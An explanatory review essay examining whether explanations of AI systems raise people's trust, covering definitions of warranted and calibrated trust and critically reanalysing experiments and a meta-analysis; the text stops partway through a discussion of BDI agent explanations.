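# Do explanations of AI systems produce trust?

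## The claim that explanations produce trust

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a system produced an output, or how the system works in general. Many current systems reach their outputs through computations that even their programmers cannot follow, and banks, courts and hospitals use some of these systems for important decisions about people. Researchers want explanations for several reasons, including to find faults in a system. Perhaps the most familiar reason is to increase trust, on the assumption that people will trust a system more readily if they learn why it gave an output.

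A diagnostic system might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and add a coloured overlay marking the part of the image that most influenced that output. Researchers have proposed such overlays as a way to raise clinicians' trust, as Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) note in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*. Whether an overlay raises a doctor's trust depends partly on what it marks. If it marks the cloudy area that already worried her, she may accept the diagnosis more readily. If it marks the hospital's stamp in the corner of the film, she has good reason to accept it less readily. Even if her trust rises, she may not act on the diagnosis, and the system may not deserve her trust.

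The overlay is only one of the common kinds of explanation:

- Feature importance ranks the inputs by how much each contributed to the output. For a loan decision, income might come first and missed payments second.
- Saliency maps, or heatmaps, do the same for the parts of an image or the words of a text.
- Counterfactuals present a case close to the real one that gets a different output, such as the same loan applicant with a slightly higher income.
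- Examples are earlier cases that resemble the present one, or that are typical of the category the system chose.
- Written justifications give reasons in ordinary language. A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its final answer, which companies often show to users in full or in summary.

The classification in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) includes all of these except reasoning traces. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found feature importance more often than any other kind of explanation, while counterfactuals appeared in only eight studies. It also found that 69 studies explained only single outputs, four explained only the system in general, and nine did both. So most of what researchers know about explanations in medicine concerns why a system produced a particular output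 rather than how the system works.

Reasoning traces are a newer kind of explanation. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) announced that users could read the raw trace of the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. For the Claude 4 models, the company returns a summary instead, according to its developer page *Extended thinking*. Researchers now test both forms as explanations. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), some participants saw science and mathematics problems with the model's answer and its trace, others saw a summary of the trace instead, and all rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

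An explanation can also be wrong about the system. It is faithful if it accurately describes what determined the output. It can be plausible, meaning that it seems convincing to its reader, without being faithful.

### Trust, and whether a system deserves it

Most work on trust in AI borrows its definition from research on trust between people. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) traces the definition to a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. In that model, you trust someone if you are willing to be vulnerable to their actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust in a machine is then a person's willingness to depend on it when something is at stake, and monitoring means checking its outputs while relying on it.

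Trust requires something to be at stake. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a loan officer who uses a credit score. The officer can trust the score only if a bad loan would be unwelcome and the officer understands that the score might be wrong. If people could answer a question well themselves and would lose nothing by a mistake, asking whether they trust the model's answer measures nothing of interest. That criticism applies to a fair number of laboratory studies. Trust is also specific to a task, so the doctor may trust her system to find pneumonia but not cracked ribs.

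Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude towards the system. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but they don't have to. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for asking questions about research papers that shows the claims in a language model's answer beside the evidence for them. Participants reported less trust in the model with this interface than with an ordinary one (a medium-sized effect), but their reliance on the model's answers did not change detectably. With 26 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in reliance. Still, it shows why a trust rating cannot replace a measurement of behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation logs have the opposite limitation, since they record what users typed next but reveal little about what those users believed.

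*On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), by Kästner, Langer and colleagues, defines trustworthiness as a property of the system that depends on two conditions. A system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does, if they came to believe it. The paper deliberately leaves "works properly" vague because the phrase has to cover more than the written specification. For example, a hiring system that treats applicants unfairly does not work properly, even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. The second condition makes trustworthiness relative to a person. A new cancer-detection system might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. Jacovi and colleagues omit this condition and call a model trustworthy if it is capable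 of doing what the person trusts it to do.

Kästner and colleagues use two cases to show that people's trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. In the first, a judge greatly trusts a racist system that assesses defendants. In the second, an elderly person who is suspicious of new technology does not trust a navigation system despite knowing that it is very reliable.

| | The person trusts it | The person does not trust it |
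|---|---|---|
| The system is trustworthy | Well-placed trust | Failed trust: the navigation system |
| The system is not trustworthy | Unwarranted trust: the judge | Well-placed caution |

More trust would help the reluctant driver but make the judge's situation much worse. The driver already has enough information about how well the system works, so it is far from clear what an explanation would add. The judge lacks that information, and an accurate explanation would help by lowering the judge's trust.

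Trust can match trustworthiness by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if the system got better or worse. In their example, a user trusts a model because its interface looks good. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a well-funded project can afford both, but if someone secretly damaged the model, the interface would look the same and the user would go on trusting it. The trust is therefore unwarranted even if the model is excellent. To test whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again.

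Trust is calibrated when its level matches how reliable the system is. Jacovi and colleagues treat calibrated trust as another name for warranted trust, but the terms are worth keeping apart because a user can trust an excellent model the right amount only because it has a good interface. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

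Trust can be calibrated overall without being calibrated case by case. Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a doctor who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones accepts 80 of them, more or less at random. Her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but she will accept about 16 of the 20 wrong diagnoses, which is overreliance, and reject about 16 of the 80 right ones, which is underreliance. She would have made fewer mistakes by accepting everything. To do better than that, she needs a way to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, and many researchers hope that explanations will provide it.

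### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Kästner and colleagues call the common assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder". A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system or is affected by its outputs. Kästner and colleagues were writing for requirements engineers, who decide what a piece of software must do. Because trust is hard to measure and hard to build to a specification, an engineer might be tempted to require explainability and expect trust to follow.

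The reasoning behind the hypothesis is that someone who understands how a system arrived at an output can compare that with how a good decision should be made, and has a reason to trust the system if the two agree. A system is explainable if someone can supply explanations of it, even if nobody ever does, whereas people in experiments react to explanations they have actually seen. Most writers ignore this difference, and in practice the evidence for and against the hypothesis is about explanations rather than explainability.

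Kästner and colleagues cite 68 works that connect explainability with trust, and quote seventeen of them. Twelve of the quotations assert the connection without hedging. For example, Nalepa and colleagues wrote in 2018 that explainability "will also enhance trust at the user side", and Gilpin and colleagues wrote in the same year that "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability". The other five hedge with a modal verb, an adjective, or both. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) used both when they wrote that explanations of the kind they studied "could help establish a more appropriate level of trust".

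Kästner and colleagues chose their quotations as illustrations, so the twelve-to-five split is not an estimate of how opinion divides. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, come closer to a count. They sorted 172 papers on trust in AI by the ethical principle that each connected with trust. Transparency and explainability accounted for 108 papers, and accountability and reliability came next with 23 each. A paper could count under more than one principle, and the collection came from a review of design patterns for responsible AI, not from XAI as a whole. Many of the 108 papers simply assumed that explainability or transparency would "build trust". Where papers did have experimental results, Duenser and Douglas found the results unclear about when explainability or transparency builds trust and for whom.

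An explanation that lowers trust in a bad system fails if the aim is trust, but succeeds if the aim is appropriate trust. The best-known statement of the second aim comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which began a four-year XAI programme in 2017. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives the aim as enabling people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The abstract of *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and others who ran and evaluated the programme, leaves out "appropriately" and gives the aim as helping users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

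Company documents also make this claim and then qualify it. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guidebook for product designers, opens by calling explanation "critical for building trust", then advises designers to help users calibrate their trust, because nobody should completely trust a system based on probabilities. In announcing that it would show Claude's reasoning, Anthropic listed trust as the first benefit, saying that readers could more easily understand and check the answers. Later in the announcement, it acknowledged that it did not know whether the displayed reasoning truly represents what happens in the model.

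Visser and colleagues also object to the cautious wording. They say that "appropriate" leaves it unclear what should happen, and that in practice much XAI work focuses on people who trust good systems too little and neglects those who trust bad ones too much. Jacovi and colleagues propose a more exact replacement, that XAI should make a system more trustworthy, raise trust in a trustworthy system, or raise distrust in an untrustworthy one, always with respect to a stated task the system is supposed to do.

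### Four claims in one phrase

"Explanations produce trust" can mean at least four things, and evidence that settles one of them may leave another untouched.

- Possibility: some explanations raise some people's trust.
- Tendency: explanations raise trust on average.
- Sufficiency: give people an explanation and their trust always rises.
- Necessity: without an explanation there is no trust.

The twelve blunt quotations make different kinds of claim. Three, including the sentence from Gilpin and colleagues, are claims of necessity; Dam, Tran and Ghose (2018), for instance, called explainability "a pre-requisite for practitioner trust". Richardson and Rosenfeld (2018) claimed a benefit "in many, if not most, cases", which is a tendency and not especially blunt. Three more describe trust only as a goal of the field, which the field may never reach. The remaining five are claims that explanations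 raise, enhance or contribute to trust, which a reader could take as statements about the average or as promises.

The easiest claim to establish is that explanations can produce trust, since one sound experiment is enough. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that when people saw a visual explanation of an AI system's decision together with text written by a language model, they rated their trust in the system higher than when they saw the visual explanation alone. The experiment compared a fuller explanation with a thinner one, and it measured trust by ratings rather than behaviour. Even so, adding explanatory text raised reported trust, which is enough to show that explanations can produce it.

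Testing whether explanations tend to produce trust requires averages over many people, and preferably over many systems and kinds of explanation, with a comparison group that saw the outputs without explanations. No single result can establish or refute the claim. Even counting how many studies found a rise in trust can mislead, because it gives a study of eight doctors the same weight as a study of eight hundred. Small studies are common in this field. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), who review 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rate every study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias and call the evidence as a whole "methodologically fragile". An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. *PaperTrail* raises the possibility that its evidence display won over some users, who valued being able to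 verify things, and put off others, who saw the model's errors.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that explanations are sufficient for trust. If a group's average trust stays the same or falls after an explanation, at least one person in the group did not come to trust more. *PaperTrail* arguably provides such a case, though displaying supporting evidence is not quite the same as explaining how the model produced its answer. Kästner and colleagues cite several clearer cases, including an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which explanations either made no difference to trust or reduced it. They also give three ordinary reasons to expect this. A defender of sufficiency can narrow the claim to good explanations, meaning faithful ones that the reader understands. That is reasonable as long as "good" is defined independently of trust. If an explanation counts as good only when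 it raises trust, the claim is true by definition and is no use to an engineer.

Similarly, anyone who trusts a system without an explanation is a counterexample to the claim that trust requires one, and such people are not hard to find. Jacovi and colleagues compare a model to a doctor whom patients trust because of a long history of correct diagnoses. A patient can know that history without hearing the doctor's reasoning.

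The hypothesis, with its phrase "suitable means", fits none of the four exactly but is closest to tendency. A suitable means to an end need not work every time, but it should work more often than by accident. Studies in which explanations failed to raise trust therefore do not refute the hypothesis outright, and Kästner and colleagues do not quite say that they do. They conclude that some explanations may well raise trust under some conditions, and that nobody should assume the hypothesis "in its generality". This conclusion is consistent with possibility and does not settle whether tendency holds.

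Each of the four claims can also be read as a claim about warranted trust, which requires different evidence. A rise in trust ratings supports this reading only if the experiment also varies how well the system works, to show what the ratings respond to. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024), 162 participants labelled items with the help of a system that, unknown to them, guessed at random and was wrong half the time. Some participants saw only the system's predictions, while others also saw explanations that the researchers had designed to justify whatever the system predicted. Those who saw explanations rated their trust higher and changed their answers to match the system's more often. The study clearly shows that it is possible for explanations to produce trust. It is also a counterexample to the claim that explanations are sufficient for warranted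 trust, because they increased trust in a system that was not trustworthy.

Explanations could never be sufficient for warranted trust, because no explanation can create it in a system that does not deserve trust. An explanation of such a system can at most make people warier, so a sensible version of the claim has to count warranted distrust as a success too, as Jacovi and colleagues do. For necessity, the link between the two readings is reversed, so a counterexample to the warranted reading also refutes the other. One such counterexample is a patient who knows a doctor's record and so has warranted trust without ever seeing an explanation.

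## How explanations can raise trust, and by how much

An explanation raises people's trust in an AI system only if the information in it changes what they expect of the system. This might happen in at least four ways.

The most obvious way an explanation can raise trust, and the one behind the explainability-trust hypothesis, is by giving reasons that match the reader's own view of what a good decision should be based on. For example, the overlay might mark the area that already worried the doctor. This can only work on someone who has such a view, so it should work better on experts than on people who consult the system because they don't know the subject. The doctor also has to believe that the overlay marks what really influenced the system's diagnosis.

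An explanation can also make a system more predictable. A loan officer who learns that a model lowers an applicant's score sharply after two missed payments can guess how it will treat the next applicant, and may be more willing to depend on it as a result. For this to happen, she has to apply what she learned to new cases, which is harder than understanding a single explanation. She also has to approve of the decisions she predicts, and she may not if, for example, the model rejects everyone from one district.

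An explanation might raise trust by showing where the system is competent. If it separates findings with strong evidence from those with weak evidence, a doctor can rely on the strong ones. But she needs to believe the system's estimate of its own certainty, and her trust should rise only when that certainty is high.

Lastly, an explanation can make a decision seem fair. A rejected job applicant may accept the outcome more readily if she learns that it was based on her qualifications and not her age. To judge the decision fair, she must know which factors would be unfair and believe that the explanation lists every factor that mattered. Not everyone knows what to look for. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite work by Jussupow and colleagues, who found that people with little awareness of gender stereotypes were more likely to trust a gender-biased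 system.

All four routes require people to notice the explanation, understand it, believe it, and learn nothing from it that counts against the system. These conditions often fail. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the only earlier large study of explanations for magnified skin images, clinicians mostly ignored the explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment, some participants found explanations of the system's uncertainty confusing. If each condition held for four readers in five, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about two in five. Explanations are therefore unlikely to have a large effect on average trust.

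### Three experiments in which trust rose

Chanda and colleagues built a system that looks for features from a list that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that are typical of melanoma. In three rounds at least two weeks apart, clinicians diagnosed the same 15 images without being told that they were the same. In the first round they worked alone, in the second they saw the system's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw which features it had found and where. In the last two rounds they rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 10. The 116 clinicians who finished the study trusted the system's diagnoses an average of 17.5% more when they also saw the explanations.

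That percentage makes the effect look larger than it was. The average rating was about 6.7 without explanations and 6.95 with them, a rise of roughly 3.5%. The higher figure seems to be an average of the percentage changes on individual images, which gives increases more weight than equal decreases. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the average rating stays the same but the average percentage change is +25%. The explanations also came in the last round for everyone, so some of the rise may be due to familiarity with the images or the system.

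Agreeing with the system's diagnosis mattered far more to clinicians' trust than getting an explanation. Across the two rounds with the system, they rated their trust at 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they did not, a gap more than ten times the rise that came with explanations.

The study could also directly test whether matching reasons raise trust, because in the first round the clinicians had marked the features behind their own diagnoses. When clinician and system agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between shared reasons and trust was only 0.087. (A correlation of 0 means no linear connection and 1 a perfect one.) It was 0.23 for melanomas but slightly negative, at −0.1, for harmless moles. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the result for moles arose because the system usually explained them with the label "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles melanoma, which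 many clinicians disagreed with. This could explain why the correlation disappeared, though not really why it turned negative.

So there is some support for the idea that people trust a system whose reasons they share, but only for one of the two diagnoses. There may also be a limit to how far a system can match its users' reasons, because users differ among themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the system's reasons and a clinician's was 0.27, and between two clinicians looking at the same image it was only 0.28.

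The same experiment offers little support for the competence route. The explanations distinguished "strong evidence" of a feature from "some evidence", but average trust was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had strong evidence for none.

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a second positive result. The study examined how to explain Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by trying some, modelling the results and choosing what to try next. Engineers use it to tune machines, but the 213 participants in this "Eggsbert" study tuned an imaginary egg cooker, adjusting quantities such as the mass of the egg and the altitude until they got a perfect soft-boiled egg. The system recommended settings that were close but partly wrong, and participants had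 five attempts to correct them. For the first three eggs, they saw only the recommended settings. For the next three, they also saw a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text explaining which settings to leave alone and within what range to adjust the others.

Participants cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without explanations and 54% with them. Their average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much scores vary). The format of the explanations made no detectable difference.

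The rise in success is much more impressive than the rise in trust, and may have caused the rise in trust. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that good results may have influenced what participants said about their understanding and confidence. The explanations were also practical advice, so participants had reason to think better of the system because it had become more useful. Everyone did the eggs without explanations first, and there was no comparison group that never got explanations, so we don't know how much of the change came from practice.

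Within the questionnaire, ratings of the system's reliability and competence rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5. Ratings of how understandable and predictable it was stayed at 3.3, even though participants agreed more strongly, on a separate question, that they could understand its recommendations. Familiarity also rose, as expected after more time with the system. So did participants' general propensity to trust, which is supposed to be a personal trait and should not change much in 25 minutes. This suggests that some of the increase came from participants feeling better about the whole exercise.

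Röber and colleagues measured trust by what people did. They split 236 participants into four groups and had them estimate house prices with the help of a model. One group saw no explanations, and another saw feature importance. The other two saw counterfactuals, which described how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price €50,000 lower. One of these groups saw a single alternative house, with one value for each feature, while the other saw intervals, such as a living area between 90 and 100 square metres.

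After practising on 40 houses, participants saw 30 more and decided for each one whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect.

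The size of the effect is hard to judge from the paper. Röber and colleagues report a regression coefficient of 3.99, which, taken literally, means a participant's odds of choosing the model were multiplied by about 54. A coefficient that large usually means many people chose the model almost every time or almost never, so it is a poor guide to the average change. Röber and colleagues also overstate the evidence for intervals. Only intervals beat having no explanation, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not establish that intervals are better than the other two.

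For half of the 30 houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features from participants. The explanation made no detectable difference to reliance on the model for these houses, although it raised reliance when participants saw all ten features. With features hidden, every group chose the model more than half the time.

This experiment also tested predictability by asking participants, during the practice, to guess what the model would predict for 20 of the houses. No group was significantly better than any other. Predictability ratings were also flat in the egg study, so trust or reliance rose in both experiments without any sign that people could predict the system better. Explanations might still build trust through predictability over weeks or months of use, but neither experiment lasted long enough to show it.

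### The average over ninety studies

Three experiments with positive results show that explanations can raise trust, but not that they usually do. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, examined the wider claim with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. They found 1,305 records and kept the 90 that reported the statistics they needed.

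The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196. Squaring that number shows that about 4% of the variation in trust goes with variation in explainability. If both quantities follow bell curves, about 56 out of every 100 cases with above-average explainability will also have above-average trust, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

Atf and Lewis give a 95% interval of 0.174 to 0.218 for this average. The interval is narrow because the 90 studies together contain a lot of data. It shows how precise the estimated average is, not what correlation to expect in any particular hospital or bank.

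Two other figures describe how much the studies differ. The first, I², estimates how much of the variation in results remains after accounting for the limited number of participants in each study. It is 78%, which suggests that most of the variation reflects real differences between the studies, perhaps in their systems, explanations, participants or ways of measuring trust.

The other figure, tau², is 0.009 and estimates the variance of the true correlation across settings. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.095. The true correlation should therefore lie between about 0.01 and 0.38, roughly two standard deviations either side of the average, in about 95% of settings. This approximate range, which Atf and Lewis do not calculate, assumes that the true correlations follow a bell curve and ignores the uncertainty in both the average and tau². Still, it is more useful than the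 published interval to someone deciding whether to add explanations to a system, because the connection with trust in that setting might be almost absent or twice as strong as the average.

If these numbers are right, explainability and trust are positively but weakly correlated. This correlation does not show that adding explanations raises trust by that amount. Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires. If the same people also rated how explainable a system was, those who liked the system may have rated it highly on both, which would create a correlation even if the explanations had no effect. Trusting a system could also make people more inclined to think its explanations are good.

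The paper also has some careless inconsistencies. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the analysis. "Weak" is correct by their own cut-offs, which define moderate as 0.3 to 0.5. Partway through, they restate the correlation as 0.194, with a different interval and a test statistic less than half as large, and do not explain the change. They say they excluded qualitative studies that lacked statistics, but also that 30 of the 90 studies they kept measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews. Some of those studies may have collected numbers too, but the paper does not explain how Atf and Lewis got correlations from interviews.

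A small positive average is still plausible. The rise in trust in the egg study converts to a correlation of roughly 0.13 on the same scale, well within the range.

### Attitude and behaviour as measures

How much trust an explanation produces also depends on what researchers count as trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which researchers infer from what people do. They reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. All 22 measured behaviour, a requirement for inclusion, and 20 also asked participants for subjective ratings of some kind.

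Researchers can measure the behaviour in more than one way. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the system's. It includes cases where a doctor would have diagnosed melanoma anyway, so it can be high even if nobody pays attention to the system. The switch fraction is the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. It measures reliance more closely, but researchers can calculate it only if they ask for an answer before showing the advice, as most of the experiments in the review did.

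In the melanoma study, clinicians agreed with the system 77.1% of the time without explanations and 79.5% with them. Agreement that would have occurred anyway probably inflates both figures about equally, since the images and the system's diagnoses were the same both times. The difference of 2.4 percentage points, which is small like the change in the ratings, is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the explanations changed behaviour, apart from any effect of seeing the images a third time.

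Raees and Papangelis point out, however, that people may trust a system a great deal because it agrees with them, and that they may have to rely on one they do not much trust. The house-price experiment probably shows reliance without extra trust. When the researchers hid three features, participants had less to base their own estimates on, which gave them a good reason to let the model decide, whatever they thought of it. Röber and colleagues measured behaviour because critics regard trust questionnaires as unreliable and open to misinterpretation, but their own results suggest that behaviour can be just as hard to interpret.

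Warren and colleagues measured both in the same experiment. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage, and participants could open two documents containing the evidence. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third read text that only restated the verdict and the certainty.

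| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated helpfulness of the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Used the model's verdict | 57.8% | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Participants found the explanations helpful, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the model's verdict or in their trust ratings. The most likely reason is that people without explanations read more of the evidence (last row), which may have told them much of what an explanation would have. The experiment was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed an increase as small as the one in the egg study.

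People who rated their trust higher used the model's verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.425. That is fairly strong for this kind of research, though it leaves more than 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. But Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups. The groups had similar trust ratings and used the verdicts about equally often, so the overall correlation could hardly be positive if all three were negative. One set of figures is almost certainly wrong, perhaps only in its sign.

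The questionnaire may not have measured trust. Jingyi Sun, who worked on the experiment, included it in a doctoral thesis later that year, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026). The thesis keeps the numbers but reinterprets the trust scale as a measure of "subjective reliance". If the scale measures how much people feel they rely on the model, rather than an attitude such as trust, its correlation with their behaviour may show little more than that they can describe what they have just done, because they filled in the questionnaire after making all eight decisions.

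## When explanations leave trust unchanged or lower it

People can find an explanation helpful without trusting the system more, as happened in the fact-checking experiment. Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why explanations might fail to raise trust: the person may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a problem with the system, and the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system.

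Earlier research makes each reason plausible. It found that some people trust automated systems very highly from the start, that programmers often use explanations to find bugs, and that many explanations are too technical for laypeople. Kästner and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether these are the actual reasons explanations fail. Experiments suggest that an explanation may also fail because it tells people what they already know or gives them too much information.

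Complete trust is probably the least important of the five, at least in experiments. If it were common, average ratings would be near the top of the scale, and they rarely are. Clinicians in the melanoma study rated their trust at about 6.7 out of 10 on average before they saw any explanations. Some of them may already have trusted the system completely, but the average could still have risen considerably. Complete trust also cannot explain why trust sometimes falls.

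### Explanations that look wrong

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested the same kinds of explanation on good and bad systems. Participants imagined that they ran a company's social media page and judged whether 15 tweets were offensive. They then judged the same 15 tweets again, described as "very similar" ones, with help from a classifier that labelled each tweet as offensive or not. Each person's classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The 3% classifier was essentially the 97% one trained on reversed labels.

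Some participants saw only the classifier's answers. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. To check that the influential words were faithful explanations, the researchers gave each classifier only those four words. Each classifier gave the same answer as it had for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with about 75% for random words.

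The experiment produced 286 usable responses, or about 32 for each combination of classifier and explanation. The table shows average trust ratings from a questionnaire and how often participants switched to the classifier's answer when their own was correct and the classifier's was wrong.

| | No explanation | Faithful words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the 97% classifier | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
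| Trust in the 76% classifier | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Trust in the 3% classifier | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Followed errors of the 97% classifier | 6% | 36% | 17% |
| Followed errors of the 76% classifier | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Followed errors of the 3% classifier | 9% | 7% | 7% |

Explanations never raised reported trust. They lowered trust in the best classifier by 0.3, or about 0.6 of a standard deviation, more than twice the rise in the egg study. This drop was nearly as large as the difference in trust between the 97% and 76% classifiers without explanations.

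Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that participants expected the classifier to reason as a person would. The best classifier was a neural network, which relies on statistical patterns, so the words that influence it can look odd even when its answer is right. If participants did expect human reasoning, the explanations lowered trust because they seemed to reveal a problem. But random words lowered trust just as much, even though they gave no information about the classifier. Participants apparently reacted to explanations that looked wrong, whether or not the classifier worked that way. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask for their reasons.

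With the 76% classifier, faithful words left trust unchanged, but random words lowered it. Random words also lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the system, from 3.7 to 2.9 out of 5. Kästner and colleagues expected an explanation people cannot understand to leave their trust unchanged. This result suggests that such an explanation can lower trust, perhaps because people blame the system for the nonsense.

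Explanations did not change trust in the worst classifier that Papenmeier and colleagues tested. Participants could recognise an offensive tweet themselves, and nearly every answer they saw was wrong, so an explanation added little. The researchers conclude that faithful explanations cannot trick users into trusting a bad classifier. That may be true only when the classifier is this obviously bad, since Sadeghi and colleagues found that explanations raised trust in a random guesser that was right half the time.

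Participants' behavior with the best classifier did not match the trust they reported. Those who saw faithful words reported less trust than those who saw no explanation, but they were far more likely to follow the classifier when it was wrong (36% against 6%). They were also about twice as likely to do so as those who saw random words, although the two groups reported the same trust. However, each participant had only about one chance to follow an error by this classifier, so the percentages represent roughly eleven people and two people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous, and the pattern does not appear with the other two classifiers.

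A study by Ud Din and colleagues is a closer example of an explanation that reveals a fault. In it, radiologists looking for prostate lesions reported less trust after seeing explanations that located the lesions poorly. Even here, the fault may not have been in the system, because a model can detect a lesion correctly while the heatmap method marks the wrong place.

### Too much information

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an experiment in a real online course where students graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, generous or unreliable graders. Students needed good enough grades to get a certificate.

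All 103 students saw their final grade. One group learned only that it came from their peers, a second also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third read the description and saw the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. The students then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Each student's trust score was the average of their answers, from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the grade the student had given their own essay.

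| | Grade only | Description of the adjustment | Description and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower grade than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Across all the students, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust, but its effect depended on whether a student was disappointed. Disappointed students trusted the system much less than the others when they saw only the grade, about as much as the others when they read the description, and again much less than the others when they also saw the original grades.

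Kizilcec concludes that the description restored the disappointed students' trust and that the extra information then eroded it. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests. With the description, disappointed students had higher trust scores and the other students had lower ones, and both differences helped close the gap between them. Kizilcec tested the size of the gap in each group but reports no test of the disappointed students' rise from 3.02 to 3.72, and each group had fewer than 40 students. A description could also raise the score just by improving students' understanding, since one of the four questions behind the score was about understanding.

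The amount of information may also not have been the problem, because the original grades were a different kind of information from the description. A disappointed student might have learned from them that one peer had marked the essay very harshly, or that the algorithm had lowered the grade, and either could look like a fault in the system. Kizilcec offers two other possibilities: the numbers confused students, or they drew attention away from the fair procedure and back to the unwelcome result. Students reported understanding the grading better when they saw the description alone, which favours the first of these, but the experiment cannot separate any of the three explanations.

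*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared longer and shorter explanations of the same actions. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using stored beliefs, desires and intentions. A full explanation lists all the beliefs, goals and preferences that led to an action, while a contrastive one lists only those that explain why the agent did one thing instead of another. In one example, an agent picks up its staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. The contrastive explanation of why the agent took its own card instead of someone else's has two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

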